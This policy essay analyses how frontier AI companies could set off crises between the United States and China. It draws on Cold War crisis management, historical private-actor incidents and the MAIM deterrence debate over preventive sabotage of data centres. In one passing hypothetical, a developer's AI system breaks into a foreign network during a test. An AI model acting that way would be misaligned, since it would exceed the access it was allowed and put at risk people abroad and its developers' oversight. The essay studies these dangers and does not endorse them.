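# Private AI companies as triggers of crises between states

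## What does it take to manage a crisis between states?

A frontier AI company is a private firm that develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal calls Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the largest engines of AI innovation. Segal reports that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the US government invested about $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. The same firms hold most of the knowledge of what the models can do, and Segal warns that governments could be unprepared for a sudden advance.

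Governments owned the strategic weapons of the Cold War, and a chain of command was responsible for any missile or bomber that alarmed the other side. An AI company can alarm a foreign government by releasing a model, announcing what a model can do, or failing to stop one from breaking into computers abroad, even if its own government has decided nothing. Whether this could bring the United States and China, the two states that dominate the field, close to fighting depends partly on what a crisis is and on what governments need to keep one from becoming a war. Scholars and diplomats worked out most of the answers with nuclear weapons in mind.

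### What counts as a crisis

The definition of a crisis used here comes from the International Crisis Behavior Project, a long-running academic effort to record every military crisis between states since the end of the First World War. Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, define a foreign policy crisis as a situation in which a change in a state's external or internal environment leads its highest decision-makers to perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time in which to respond, and a high probability of involvement in military hostilities.

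In a crisis between states, leaders see a threat to something they value, have little time to respond, and expect hostilities. A quarrel between two governments over export licences is a diplomatic dispute, because neither expects shooting and either can let the matter drag on for years. A foreign product that wipes a tenth off a country's stock market in a day may threaten something its leaders value and leave them little time, but it remains a market shock unless they also come to expect hostilities. A war differs from a crisis because the hostilities have already begun, though the International Crisis Behavior Project does count some crises during wars, when an adverse change in the military balance takes the place of the expected fighting. The expectation of hostilities is the hardest condition to meet, which limits the number of cases. The project's *Version 16* (2025) lists 512 international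 crises from 1918 to 2021.

Under this definition, a general, a rebel group or a company could cause the change, provided that the affected state's leaders perceive the three conditions. The definition also covers one-sided crises, in which a government believes itself in crisis because of an adversary's words or acts while the adversary sees no crisis. Hewitt and Wilkenfeld identified 109 of these in the project's data up to 1994, and found that states behaved differently in them than in two-sided crises. A government whose company has just launched a product could easily be the side that sees no crisis. The original stake does not have to be large. According to HCSS's *Back to the Brink*, a study from a research centre in The Hague, escalation leads to further escalation because not losing becomes a goal of its own once a crisis has started.

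### George's requirements

Crisis management is the effort to protect one's interests in a crisis while avoiding war. The political scientist Alexander George did much to turn it into a set of working rules. In *Presidential Control of Force* (1967), he drew seven criteria from how President Kennedy and his advisers compared their options in the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 an American reconnaissance plane photographed sites that the Soviet Union was secretly preparing in Cuba for medium-range nuclear missiles. Intelligence specialists thought the missiles would be ready to fire in about ten days.

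George's first requirement is that a state limit its aims. Kennedy decided to demand only the removal of the missiles, although some of his advisers had at first wanted to demand more and others less. He did not use the crisis to try to overthrow Fidel Castro. This restraint mattered because an opponent who suspects a larger aim has less reason to concede the smaller one.

The means had to be limited as well, and George separated "gross military capabilities" from "usable options". The United States could certainly bomb the missile sites, and nearly everyone who first considered the problem favoured doing so. But planners found that a quick strike on the sites alone would not work, because aircraft would also have to hit airfields, air defences and warhead stores. The attack would probably kill Russians, and nobody could promise that it would destroy every missile before one was launched.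 A naval blockade looked almost irrelevant to missiles already on the island, but it could begin without a shot being fired. George judged that, as an opening move, the air strike failed five of the seven criteria, while the blockade met four and was weak or doubtful on two.

The other requirements concern how a leader uses the chosen means, and the blockade illustrates each one. *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, by George, Hall and Simons, reconstructs the blockade almost hour by hour.

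Political control meant that the president authorised each military step and could change it as events developed. The navy wanted to intercept ships 800 miles from Cuba, beyond easy reach of the fighter aircraft based there. On the evening of 23 October the British ambassador suggested giving the Soviets more time to think, and Kennedy moved the interception line in to 500 miles for that political reason, even though the navy's military argument was sound.

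During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy paused between moves, which gave Moscow time to interpret each one. He announced the blockade on a Monday, proclaimed it on Tuesday after the Organization of American States had approved it, and put it into force on Wednesday. He let through a Soviet tanker and then an East German passenger ship. The first ship the navy boarded, on Friday, was the *Marucla*, which was Panamanian-owned, registered in Lebanon and under Soviet charter. Kennedy chose it because he could show that the blockade was real without boarding a Soviet ship.

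For the signals to be clear, the military moves had to match the demand, so that the opponent would not mistake them for a bluff or the start of a general war. Kennedy believed words alone would not persuade the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, so he backed his speech with a strategic alert and a large build-up of forces around the Caribbean. George's rules also call for diplomacy alongside every use of force, and for avoiding any attack so severe that the opponent must retaliate at once.

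Kennedy gave Khrushchev the way out he needed by publicly making a conditional pledge not to invade Cuba and privately assuring him that American Jupiter missiles would soon leave Turkey. *Nuclear Crisis Management and "Cyberwar"* (Cimbala, 2011) lists such a face-saving exit among the attributes of successful crisis management, along with undistorted communication, less time pressure and an accurate view of the other side's intentions.

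George did not think these rules alone settled the crisis. They conflicted with the need to pressure Khrushchev, who used the time Kennedy's caution gave him to test American resolve while work on the sites continued. On 27 October Kennedy turned to something close to an ultimatum, and Khrushchev accepted his terms the next day. Much of the evidence comes from memoirs by Kennedy's brother and aides, who had reason to remember the White House as cool and deliberate. Even allowing for this bias, having time to decide was important. Kennedy later said he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had been forced to act within the first day.

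George's counter-example is the Korean War. In October 1950 President Truman authorised General Douglas MacArthur to keep fighting if Chinese troops appeared, as long as MacArthur judged that his forces had a reasonable chance of success. When Chinese troops did appear, Truman's senior advisers grew alarmed at how widely MacArthur had scattered his army, but each waited for another to raise it with the president. MacArthur kept advancing towards the Chinese border, and in late November a Chinese offensive drove his forces into the longest retreat in American history. George stresses that MacArthur never exceeded his instructions. Truman had delegated the most important decision to a general who put more weight on the possible gains, and less on the risk, than Washington did.

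### The agreements of the Cold War

The Cuban missile crisis also showed how slowly the American and Soviet governments communicated. Anatoly Dobrynin, then Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that his embassy gave its messages to a telegraph runner and could only pray that he would not stop on the way to chat with a girl (recounted in Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*).

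American and Soviet diplomats created the hotline on 20 June 1963 by signing a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) in Geneva. The line carried text between teleprinters in Washington and Moscow by cable, with a radio circuit in reserve. Each government promised to keep its own end working and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. Kennedy (1963) presented it as a first step towards reducing the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation". During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States used the line to explain the movements of its fleet in the Mediterranean so that Moscow would not misread them. The president could explain those movements because he commanded the fleet.

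The United States and the Soviet Union reached an agreement on nuclear accidents eight years after they set up the hotline. The introduction to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) lists the fears behind it: technical malfunction, human failure, a misread incident and unauthorised action. Each party agreed to guard against accidental or unauthorised use of the nuclear weapons "under its control". Each would immediately notify the other of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war, and the party whose weapon was involved would try to make it harmless. They also had to report unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. They would mainly use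 the hotline for urgent messages.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a more everyday danger. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships had bumped one another, and ships and aircraft had made threatening runs at the other side's vessels. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, the two navies agreed to avoid collisions, keep surveillance ships at a safe distance, stop simulating attacks, and give three to five days' notice of dangerous exercises. Complaints went through naval attachés, and the parties met every year to review the record. Smith's *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* says the negotiation took only two sessions of nine days because naval staffs treated it as a practical matter and kept it away from political attention. In a 1973 protocol, each state also promised not to make mock attacks on the other's nonmilitary vessels, but the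 protocol placed no duties on the owners of those vessels.

By the late 1980s the two governments wanted a channel for routine warnings. In a 1987 agreement, which the U.S. State Department has published, they set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital, "on behalf of and under the control of its respective Government". Officials in the two centres exchange notifications and, if they wish, goodwill messages. According to the State Department, the centres have no crisis management role. They are useful because they prevent a planned, harmless event from looking like an attack. The clearest case is the 1988 agreement on missile launches, whose text the Federation of American Scientists has published. At least 24 hours before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, each state had to tell the other the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact.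 The 1971 agreement had required advance notice only of launches that would leave national territory in the other party's direction.

It is hard to measure how much these arrangements contributed to peace. John Lehman, the American navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents at sea were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, but this was an official's impression rather than a count. Ruhl observes that most hotline traffic is secret and that nobody can know what would have happened without hotlines. Still, the two sides kept renewing the arrangements and modernised the hotline in 1971, 1984 and 1988, which suggests they thought it was useful.

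### Who held the weapons

All of these agreements rest on the premise that each signatory commanded the forces that could provoke the other. A state can give a day's notice of a missile launch because it schedules the launch. It can promise that its captains will stop simulating attacks because it can court-martial a captain who disobeys. A later agreement on dangerous military activities, which the United Nations (1990) published in its Treaty Series, covers only the conduct of "armed forces", a term that on the Soviet side means the armed forces and the border troops.

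Leaders have never fully controlled their own forces in a crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy tracked and harassed six Soviet submarines and forced them to the surface. George and his colleagues thought this pressure probably persuaded Khrushchev to turn his ships back. Aboard one of the submarines, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, only the veto of Vasily Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, prevented a nuclear attack. The pressure that may have helped end the crisis also nearly started a nuclear war, and the decision lay with submarine officers whom neither leader was directing. Cimbala quotes George's warning that a great many standing orders take effect when a crisis begins, and that leaders may not know what all of them are.

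Still, Arkhipov was an officer under orders, and his government could discipline him, change his instructions or remove the nuclear weapons from his boat. The 1971 agreement likewise treated unauthorised acts as failures within a chain of command, which the state in charge would report and correct.

A frontier AI company stands outside any such chain. It can provoke a rival government, but it takes no part in negotiations between governments, and their agreements don't bind it unless its home government writes them into domestic law. Ruhl proposes the 1963 and 1971 agreements as models for handling AI incidents, including accidents with civilian models, and Washington and Beijing already have hotlines that could carry the messages. But an official who has to warn Beijing about a company's model must first learn from the company that something has gone wrong, then depend on its engineers to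 explain what the model is doing and to stop it. Kennedy, by contrast, could move a blockade line 300 miles by telephoning his defence secretary. Truman had delegated too much authority to MacArthur, but he could take it back, and he relieved MacArthur of his command in April 1951.

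## Have private actors set off crises between states before?

The clearest precedent for a private actor starting a crisis between states is a raid into the Transvaal, a Boer republic in southern Africa. Truman could dismiss MacArthur because MacArthur worked for him, but the commander of this raid worked for a company. The British government tried to recall him in the last days of 1895. Four later cases fit less well, and most of them never became crises in the strict sense used here: a Norwegian research rocket in 1995, Google's quarrel with China in 2010, a Sony film about North Korea in 2014, and the limits of Starlink's satellite coverage near Crimea in 2022.

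### The Jameson Raid

The Transvaal was an independent state under loose British overlordship, with enormous gold deposits. British immigrants had come in large numbers to work the mines, and President Paul Kruger's government refused them equal political rights. Cecil Rhodes, prime minister of the neighbouring Cape Colony, wanted to remove Kruger from power. He also ran the British South Africa Company, a private firm with a royal charter, its own territory and armed police. He planned for the company's men to ride to Johannesburg in support of an immigrant uprising. The organisers in Johannesburg advised waiting, but on 29 December 1895 the company's administrator, Leander Starr Jameson, crossed the border with about 600 men.

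What London knew at that point is still disputed. The official account is a despatch by the colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, printed in the government's journal, The London Gazette, on 7 February 1896. Chamberlain wrote that someone had suggested to him on 29 December that the company's police might be used to force matters in Johannesburg. He said he found the idea almost incredible but telegraphed a warning to the British high commissioner at the Cape, though Jameson had already left by then.

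Attempts to stop Jameson failed. The raiders had cut the telegraph wire, which delayed the first order to return. A British official in the neighbouring protectorate sent a messenger within 40 minutes of receiving the order, and the messenger caught up with the column about halfway to Johannesburg. Jameson sent back word that he would attend to the despatches. He replied to a second messenger in writing that he was short of food and had to go on, so Chamberlain authorised spending on food and forage to remove that excuse. On 1 January Chamberlain had the newspapers in three cities told that the government, the high commissioner and Rhodes himself repudiated the raid. Boer forces surrounded Jameson the next day, and he surrendered.

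Germany had its own interests in the Transvaal. On 31 December Berlin privately demanded that Britain recognise the republic's independence, according to the historian Longson (2014). The circle around Kaiser Wilhelm II saw the raid as typical British belligerence rather than a company's adventure. Germany prepared a small force to land in Portuguese East Africa and march inland to protect German property, and only the news of Jameson's failure kept it from setting out. On 3 January the Kaiser instead sent Kruger a telegram congratulating him on restoring peace "without appealing to friendly powers for help" (*The Krüger Telegram (1896)*, German History in Documents and Images).

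The telegram enraged the British public, which took it as a hint that German help would have been available. On 8 January the British government announced a "Flying Squadron" of two battleships and four cruisers, and it later sent three cruisers to shadow three German ones off the East African coast. Germany backed down quickly. Longson finds no German plan to fight and reports another historian's view that Berlin was testing British resolve. If so, the German government had understood the raid well enough and saw it as an opportunity.

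This was clearly a crisis for the Transvaal, since an armed column was riding to overthrow its government, but it was a borderline case between Britain and Germany. Both governments moved warships and had prestige at stake, but probably neither expected a war.

Peace between Britain and the Transvaal lasted less than four years after the raid. Kruger handed his prisoners over to Britain for trial, which Chamberlain called prudent and magnanimous, and the company eventually paid almost £1 million in compensation. But a London court sentenced Jameson to only fifteen months in prison, and much of the press treated him as a hero. In May 1896 The Spectator's *News of the Week* reported that Rhodes had plainly sanctioned the raid and had deceived Chamberlain. Later historians used private letters to argue that Chamberlain had known of the plans and failed to stop them. Jeeves's *Raiding the Raid*,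 a summary of a 1997 conference on the raid, calls the Boers' suspicion of Chamberlain well founded. Kruger later avoided an invitation to talks in London because he expected to negotiate with men who had plotted against his country.

Historians disagree about how much the raid contributed to the war that began in 1899. At the conference, one speaker argued that the two seem connected only in hindsight, and another that the conflict was already irreconcilable before the raid. Jeeves's middle position seems the most plausible. The raid did not make war inevitable, but it destroyed trust, pushed the Transvaal into an alliance with the neighbouring Orange Free State, and led Chamberlain to champion the immigrants openly, which he did on 4 January 1896, two days after Jameson surrendered.

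### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The launch was a civilian project rather than a private company's, but it is relevant here because no government intended it as a signal.

Norway's government knew about the launch. The scientists had notified thirty countries, including Russia, and the notice reached the Russian foreign ministry in good time, but it never reached the general staff or the radar crews. An unnamed Russian general later explained that the notice mentioned warning seafarers, and that ministry officials took this literally and passed the warning to sailors.

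On Russian radar, the rocket looked like a Trident missile launched from an American submarine. A single missile could have been the start of a surprise attack, meant to explode at high altitude and blind Russia's radars before the rest arrived. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides brought him the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch, and Russian submarine commanders received orders to prepare for retaliation. Russian procedures allowed ten minutes for a decision, and it took about eight to establish that the rocket was heading out to sea. It came down near Spitsbergen, as planned, 24 minutes after launch.

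For those few minutes Russia's leaders faced all three conditions of a crisis, in a more extreme form than anyone had in 1896. Only Russia was in crisis, because nobody in Oslo or Washington knew there was anything to manage. The Soviet-American agreement of 1988 on missile launches would not have helped, because it covered the two states' own ballistic missiles and not a third country's research rocket. Norway had given the kind of notice that such agreements require, and the failure occurred within the Russian bureaucracy.

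### Google, Sony and Starlink

The three recent cases involve companies in the ordinary sense. On 12 January 2010 Google announced that hackers operating from China had broken into its systems, stolen intellectual property and tried to reach the email accounts of Chinese human rights activists. It said it would stop the censorship that Chinese law required of its Chinese search engine, even if this meant leaving the country. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said the same day that Google had already briefed the US administration, and she asked Beijing for an explanation. Nine days later, in a speech on internet freedom, she called on China to investigate.

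China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations and said the American criticism was damaging relations, while some Chinese newspapers accused Washington of using the internet to impose its values. In March, Google redirected its Chinese users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. A foreign ministry spokesman then called the affair one company's business decision and said it need not affect relations unless someone politicised it. Beijing suspended military exchanges with the United States that same winter, but it did so over the US government's decision to sell arms to Taiwan. The Google affair was a diplomatic dispute in which neither side had reason to expect fighting.

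Sony Pictures provoked North Korea with *The Interview*, a comedy about two journalists whom the CIA recruits to assassinate the country's leader, Kim Jong Un. In June 2014 North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations complained that allowing the film amounted to sponsoring terrorism and to an act of war, and asked the US government to stop it. American officials knew about the film, and at least one senior diplomat had talked to Sony about it, but they had no constitutional power to ban it.

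In November 2014 hackers wiped thousands of Sony's computers and published its internal emails, and in December they threatened cinemas that planned to show the film. Sony cancelled the release. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied it. (In 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over the attack.) President Barack Obama said Sony had made a mistake by giving in and promised a proportionate response, but he called the attack vandalism rather than an act of war. Sony then released the film, and in January 2015 the United States imposed new sanctions. North Korea used the language of a crisis, but neither government behaved as if it expected hostilities. North Korea's retaliation against the company drew in the US government more than the film did.

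In the Starlink case, a company declined to act. Ukraine's forces depended on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, after Russia invaded in February 2022. That September Ukraine sent explosive drone boats towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea, and they lost their connection near the coast. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered the coverage switched off. Isaacson corrected this after Musk said that coverage there had never been on. Musk said he had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to extend it because SpaceX would have become complicit in a major act of war. According to Isaacson, Musk feared a Russian nuclear response, partly because of what the Russian ambassador had told him.

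It is unclear how much Washington knew beforehand. Musk later said that American sanctions barred him from providing service in Crimea without permission, and that he would have obeyed an order from the president to turn it on, but no order came. Russian diplomats objected to Starlink's wider role and warned at the United Nations that autumn that commercial satellites serving a military could become legitimate targets. The White House answered that it would respond to any attack on American infrastructure. Russia did not shoot at the satellites. Russia and Ukraine were already at war, and the episode did not set off a separate crisis between Russia and the United States.

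It is impossible to know whether Musk prevented one, but there is some evidence that he did not. On 29 October, Ukrainian drones did attack the fleet at Sevastopol. Russia responded by suspending its part in a deal on grain exports, and rejoined within days.

### How common are such cases?

Five cases are too few to show how often private actors cause crises, and these are a poor sample. A list of famous incidents leaves out nearly all the times a company did something similar and no foreign leader noticed. Historians remember the Jameson Raid because warships moved. Andøya has launched more than 1,200 research rockets since 1962, and only one is known to have brought out a president's nuclear briefcase. Security companies have published many reports since 2010 that accuse Chinese state hackers by name, and most led to a day or two of denials.

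The International Crisis Behavior dataset is the obvious source for how often private actors trigger crises, but no one appears to have published a count of the crises triggered by non-state actors, let alone by companies. Counting them is difficult partly because the actor that triggers a crisis need not be the adversary. *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US military, defines the trigger as the moment when a state first experiences all three conditions of a crisis. It then pairs that state with the state that was the main source of the threat. Where someone else performed the act, the study names a government behind it, though neither of the following examples involves an actor resembling a private firm. In its account, the International Atomic Energy Agency, "and indirectly the United States",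 triggered the North Korean nuclear crisis of 1993, and South Ossetia, a separatist region of Georgia, triggered a Georgian crisis in 2004, with Russia indirectly responsible.

*Revisiting the democratic peace practice* (2013) examined 447 crises from 1918 to 2005 and found that about half involved non-state actors alongside states. Non-state actors must have triggered a smaller share, since a rebel group can join a crisis that two governments began. Companies would account for only a small part of that share, because the category also includes separatists, militias and other armed groups. The International Crisis Behavior Project publishes a separate file on non-state actors and their ties to the states in each crisis, starting with 1987, so a researcher could probably produce a count for recent decades. Companies' quarrels with foreign governments are more likely to appear in the project's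 data on "near crises", in which leaders see a threat and a deadline but do not expect fighting.

Beardsley and colleagues analysed 300 crises from 1963 to 2019 and found that a state was more likely to answer a non-violent trigger without violence if its challenger spent heavily on its military or had many allies. The United States has a large military budget and many allies, but the finding offers only limited reassurance about American AI companies. The data supported only five of the study's eighteen hypotheses. The explanation offered for this finding is that a strong state which chooses a mild move looks restrained, not weak. That explanation fits poorly when a company acts on its own, because its government has not chosen the move and a rival learns little about the government's restraint.

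### What separated the contained cases from the dangerous ones

A quick disavowal helped less than one might expect. Chamberlain publicly repudiated Jameson within three days of the border crossing, which was fast for 1896, but the Kaiser still sent his telegram two days later. Washington disavowed neither Google nor Sony. It took Google's side and defended Sony's right to show the film. Neither affair came near to war, because a search engine and a comedy did not threaten anything that China or North Korea was likely to fight the United States over. North Korea came closest to saying the film was worth fighting over, but it chose a deniable attack on the studio.

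Credibility mattered more, at least where the stakes were high. Rhodes held public office, the company had its charter from the Crown, and the colonial secretary had reason to welcome a successful raid. A foreign government could reasonably doubt that London was uninvolved, and the doubts grew as evidence came out. Punishment might have made the repudiation more convincing, but a short sentence and a hero's welcome made it less so. In Norway's case, the Russians did not have to take anyone's word, because their own radar showed, just within the time available, that the rocket was flying away from them.

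The home government's ability to stop the actor is harder to assess, because control has two effects. A government with little control can fail to end a provocation that it sincerely regrets. Chamberlain had the law on his side and could threaten the company's charter, but his orders travelled by wire and horse, and Jameson ignored them when they arrived. Obama could not lawfully have stopped a film. But a government with strong powers over a company will find it harder to plead ignorance, since a rival may take any failure to use those powers as consent. Britain had both problems in the Transvaal. It could not turn Jameson back, and it had too many ties to the company for Kruger to believe that it had tried. The *Alabama* claims, in which the United States held Britain responsible for warships that private British yards had built for the Confederacy, raised the same problem in law.

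### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

The British South Africa Company resembles a frontier AI company in that it held a capability that could threaten another state, and that its home government learned late and at second hand how the company was using it. The company had a similar problem internally. Rhodes had planned an intervention, but according to Jeeves, the raid that took place was not part of anyone's plot, and probably not even Jameson's until he decided to go. A developer whose AI system breaks into a foreign network during a test would be in a comparable position, because it would have built the system but not ordered the break-in.

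The differences are large, however. The company used an armed column, which anyone would regard as an act of force, whereas most of what AI companies do is commerce or research. In this respect the Google and Sony affairs are closer precedents than the Jameson Raid, and both stayed well short of a crisis. The more alarming precedents would apply only if an AI company did something that a rival government connected with its own military security.

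The Norwegian case suggests a different limit to the comparison with AI. Russian officers could determine in eight minutes whether the rocket was a threat, because they could track its path with their own instruments. A government that suspects the worst of a new model has no equivalent test, and outsiders may need weeks to measure the model's abilities. Jameson's raid ended when he surrendered, and Kruger could hand the raiders back, but once a company publishes a model's weights, neither it nor its government can recall them, even if the government promptly and sincerely disavows the release.

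## How could an AI company's act set off a crisis?

Most releases of AI models alarm no foreign government. A company's act grows into an interstate crisis only if a rival government notices it, concludes that the technology is dangerous, suspects that someone will use it against the rival, and believes that time to respond is running out. The rival then has to respond in a way that provokes the company's home government. The process can stop at any of these points.

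### What a rival government can see

Some acts by an AI company give a rival state more information than others. When a company releases a model, foreign engineers can test it, but when it only announces one, they have little beyond the company's description. When a model breaks into computers abroad, the victim may see the damage before it knows who was responsible or whether anyone ordered the break-in. When a company publicly accuses a foreign state of hacking it, the accused government learns almost nothing about the company's models but may feel it has to respond.

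The rival then has to judge what the technology can do. The gap between the two countries matters more than the level either has reached, because a government that expects to match a new model within months has less to fear from it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observe that the United States kept its lead from 2022 to 2025 without pulling far ahead, and estimate that China is only about six months behind. They also think China could very likely steal a leading model's weights if it wanted to. Such a theft might calm the Chinese government by narrowing the gap.

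Governments can overestimate or underestimate the gap between their own AI and a rival's. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost far less to develop than its American competitors. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold cites reports that senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them. In an essay in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps expects the danger to be greatest in the long period before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), when ambiguity makes miscalculation more likely. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks.

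### From capability to intent

A powerful foreign model is a threat only if someone might use it to do harm. How threatened a rival feels depends largely on whether it thinks the state backs the company, but suspicion can grow even between governments with no hostile intentions. The political scientist Robert Jervis described how this happens in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). One state takes steps to protect itself, and another sees a possible threat and prepares for it. The first state knows it meant no harm, so it can find no innocent reason for these preparations and concludes that the other is hostile. It then prepares in turn, and both end up less safe.

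A company can start such a spiral without any government making a security decision. Washington would then be especially likely to see Beijing's reaction as unprovoked, because it would believe it had done nothing. The technology also makes intentions hard to judge, since a model that finds software flaws is useful both to people who repair them and to people who exploit them. Jervis did not think governments should always try to reassure an opponent, because concessions to a state that really is aggressive can invite further demands. A government under pressure has to guess whether its opponent is that kind of state.

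Promises of restraint could interrupt the spiral if the rival believed them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that it would, writing that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that the United States could add a ban on helping it overthrow foreign governments to the rules governing its AI models. But he thinks the United States may not want to restrict itself that much, and that little it says beforehand would bind it once it was dominant. Another difficulty is that companies write those rules and can change them.

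### Why a government might not wait

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell explained why a government might attack a rival that has not yet done anything to it. Suppose power is about to shift from one state to another. War is destructive, so both would do better to agree on terms. The rising state can promise to be generous later, but nothing will make it keep the promise once it is strong. The declining state knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. The rising state can make concessions along the way if power shifts slowly, but if the shift is large and fast enough, no concession available today can make up for it, and bargaining can fail even when both sides know all the facts.

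A simple rule captures the choice. Let p be the chance, as the threatened government sees it, that a ruinous shift in power is coming. Let q be the chance that preventive action would stop it, L the loss if it happens, and C the cost of acting, including the risk of retaliation. A government that does nothing can expect to lose p × L. A government that acts pays C and still suffers the loss whenever its action fails, so it can expect to lose C + p × (1 − q) × L. Acting is the better choice when

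p × q × L > C.

With illustrative values of L = 100, C = 30 and q = 0.5, acting is worthwhile only if p is above 0.6. If the rival is moving its computers into protected sites and q will soon fall to 0.2, the threshold for p will rise to 30 ÷ 20, or 1.5. A probability cannot exceed 1, so acting later would not be worthwhile even if the government were certain of the threat.

This changes what the government should do today. Suppose it puts p at 0.7 and could learn for certain whether the threat is real by waiting a few months. The table shows its expected gain over never acting, assuming it learns this before the harm occurs.

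| | Act now | Wait for proof, then act only if it pays |
|---|---|---|
| q stays at 0.5 | 5 | 14 |
| q falls to 0.2 | 5 | 0 |

Waiting is clearly better if the chance of success will stay the same, because the government avoids a pointless attack in the 30% of cases where there is no threat. But if that chance is about to fall, waiting is worth nothing, and the government does better to act on the evidence it has, even though the danger has not grown and the evidence has not improved.

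The rule also suggests that governments would turn to sabotage long before they turned to bombing. A cyberattack with a cost of 5 and a success rate of only 0.2 would be worthwhile at any p above 0.25. This holds only while the real cost stays low, and a government that misjudges how its rival will retaliate will get that cost wrong. The calculation also leaves out many other factors, such as domestic politics and the chance of a negotiated settlement.

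A company can raise p through its public statements alone. AI companies want investors, customers and favourable regulation, and Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* argues that these interests lead them to present leadership in AI as decisive for the global order. These claims are aimed mostly at a domestic audience, but foreign governments hear them too.

A claim that a company would make whether or not it was true carries little information. Suppose a government sees a 20% chance that a company is close to a breakthrough. If companies announce a coming breakthrough in 90% of the cases where they have one and in 60% of the cases where they do not, an announcement should raise the estimate only to about 27%. A report from a spy who also detects 90% of coming breakthroughs, but gives false alarms in only 10% of the cases where there is none, should raise it to about 69%, which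 is past the threshold of 0.6 in the example above.

A government that believed the announcement would make the same leap on much weaker evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI on AI that speeds up AI research, and argue that governments have to take such statements seriously because no state can base its security on the hope that the companies are wrong. Exaggeration can also cause the opposite problem, since a rival that has learned to ignore companies' claims may ignore a true one.

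### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known attempt to turn this logic into a strategy is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They are concerned about superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They describe MAIM as a form of deterrence in which rivals answer any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with preventive sabotage, which could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They think such sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

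The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could devastate the other even after being attacked. But under MAIM, a state threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to punish an attack afterwards as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and say it can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

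The clearest red line in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems develop their successors. According to the paper, this could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one within months or years, and most frontier AI companies are planning for it. A company could therefore cross the most important line in the theory by starting what it regards as a research project, even if its government has made no bid for dominance.

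Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make the arrangement safer by agreeing on an escalation ladder, a known order of increasingly severe steps, and by discussing which projects they would find intolerable. They also recommend inspections, building data centres far from populated areas, and finding ways to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services.

Arnold objects that states cannot observe one another well enough for this to work. They can track chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data, which DeepSeek credited for part of its success. A breakthrough could happen faster than intelligence agencies can detect it. At least a dozen American companies are developing frontier models, some at several sites, so a foreign intelligence service has a great deal to watch. Spying can also cause incidents,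 and an agent who monitors a rival's progress can steal its secrets too.

His example of a false alarm is a Chinese effort to stockpile advanced chips for a national cloud computing service. American officials mistake it for a sprint towards superintelligence and begin sabotage, and China retaliates. The opposite error would be to miss a real breakthrough until it was too late to respond. Each side might also attack first because it fears that the other will attack if it wrongly concludes a breakthrough is near.

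Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, and that MAIM's escalation ladder and inspections would reduce them. This is a reasonable defence of the proposal, but they accept that poor visibility could plausibly drive states to escalate early or by mistake, which is the main danger when states are watching a company's ordinary work.

The two camps also disagree about whether data centres should be easy to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that mutual sabotage is stable only if states can see and disrupt each other's projects. Security would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments in. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller,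 2026) argues for making the AI industry more resilient, so that attacking it is no longer worthwhile.

In the rule above, resilience lowers q. Rivals have little reason to attack once everyone knows that q is low and will stay low. The danger comes during the transition, when a rival can see that it is losing its chance to attack. A company that tightened its security or moved a data centre underground to keep out ordinary thieves could unintentionally add to the pressure to attack soon.

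### How likely is a preventive attack?

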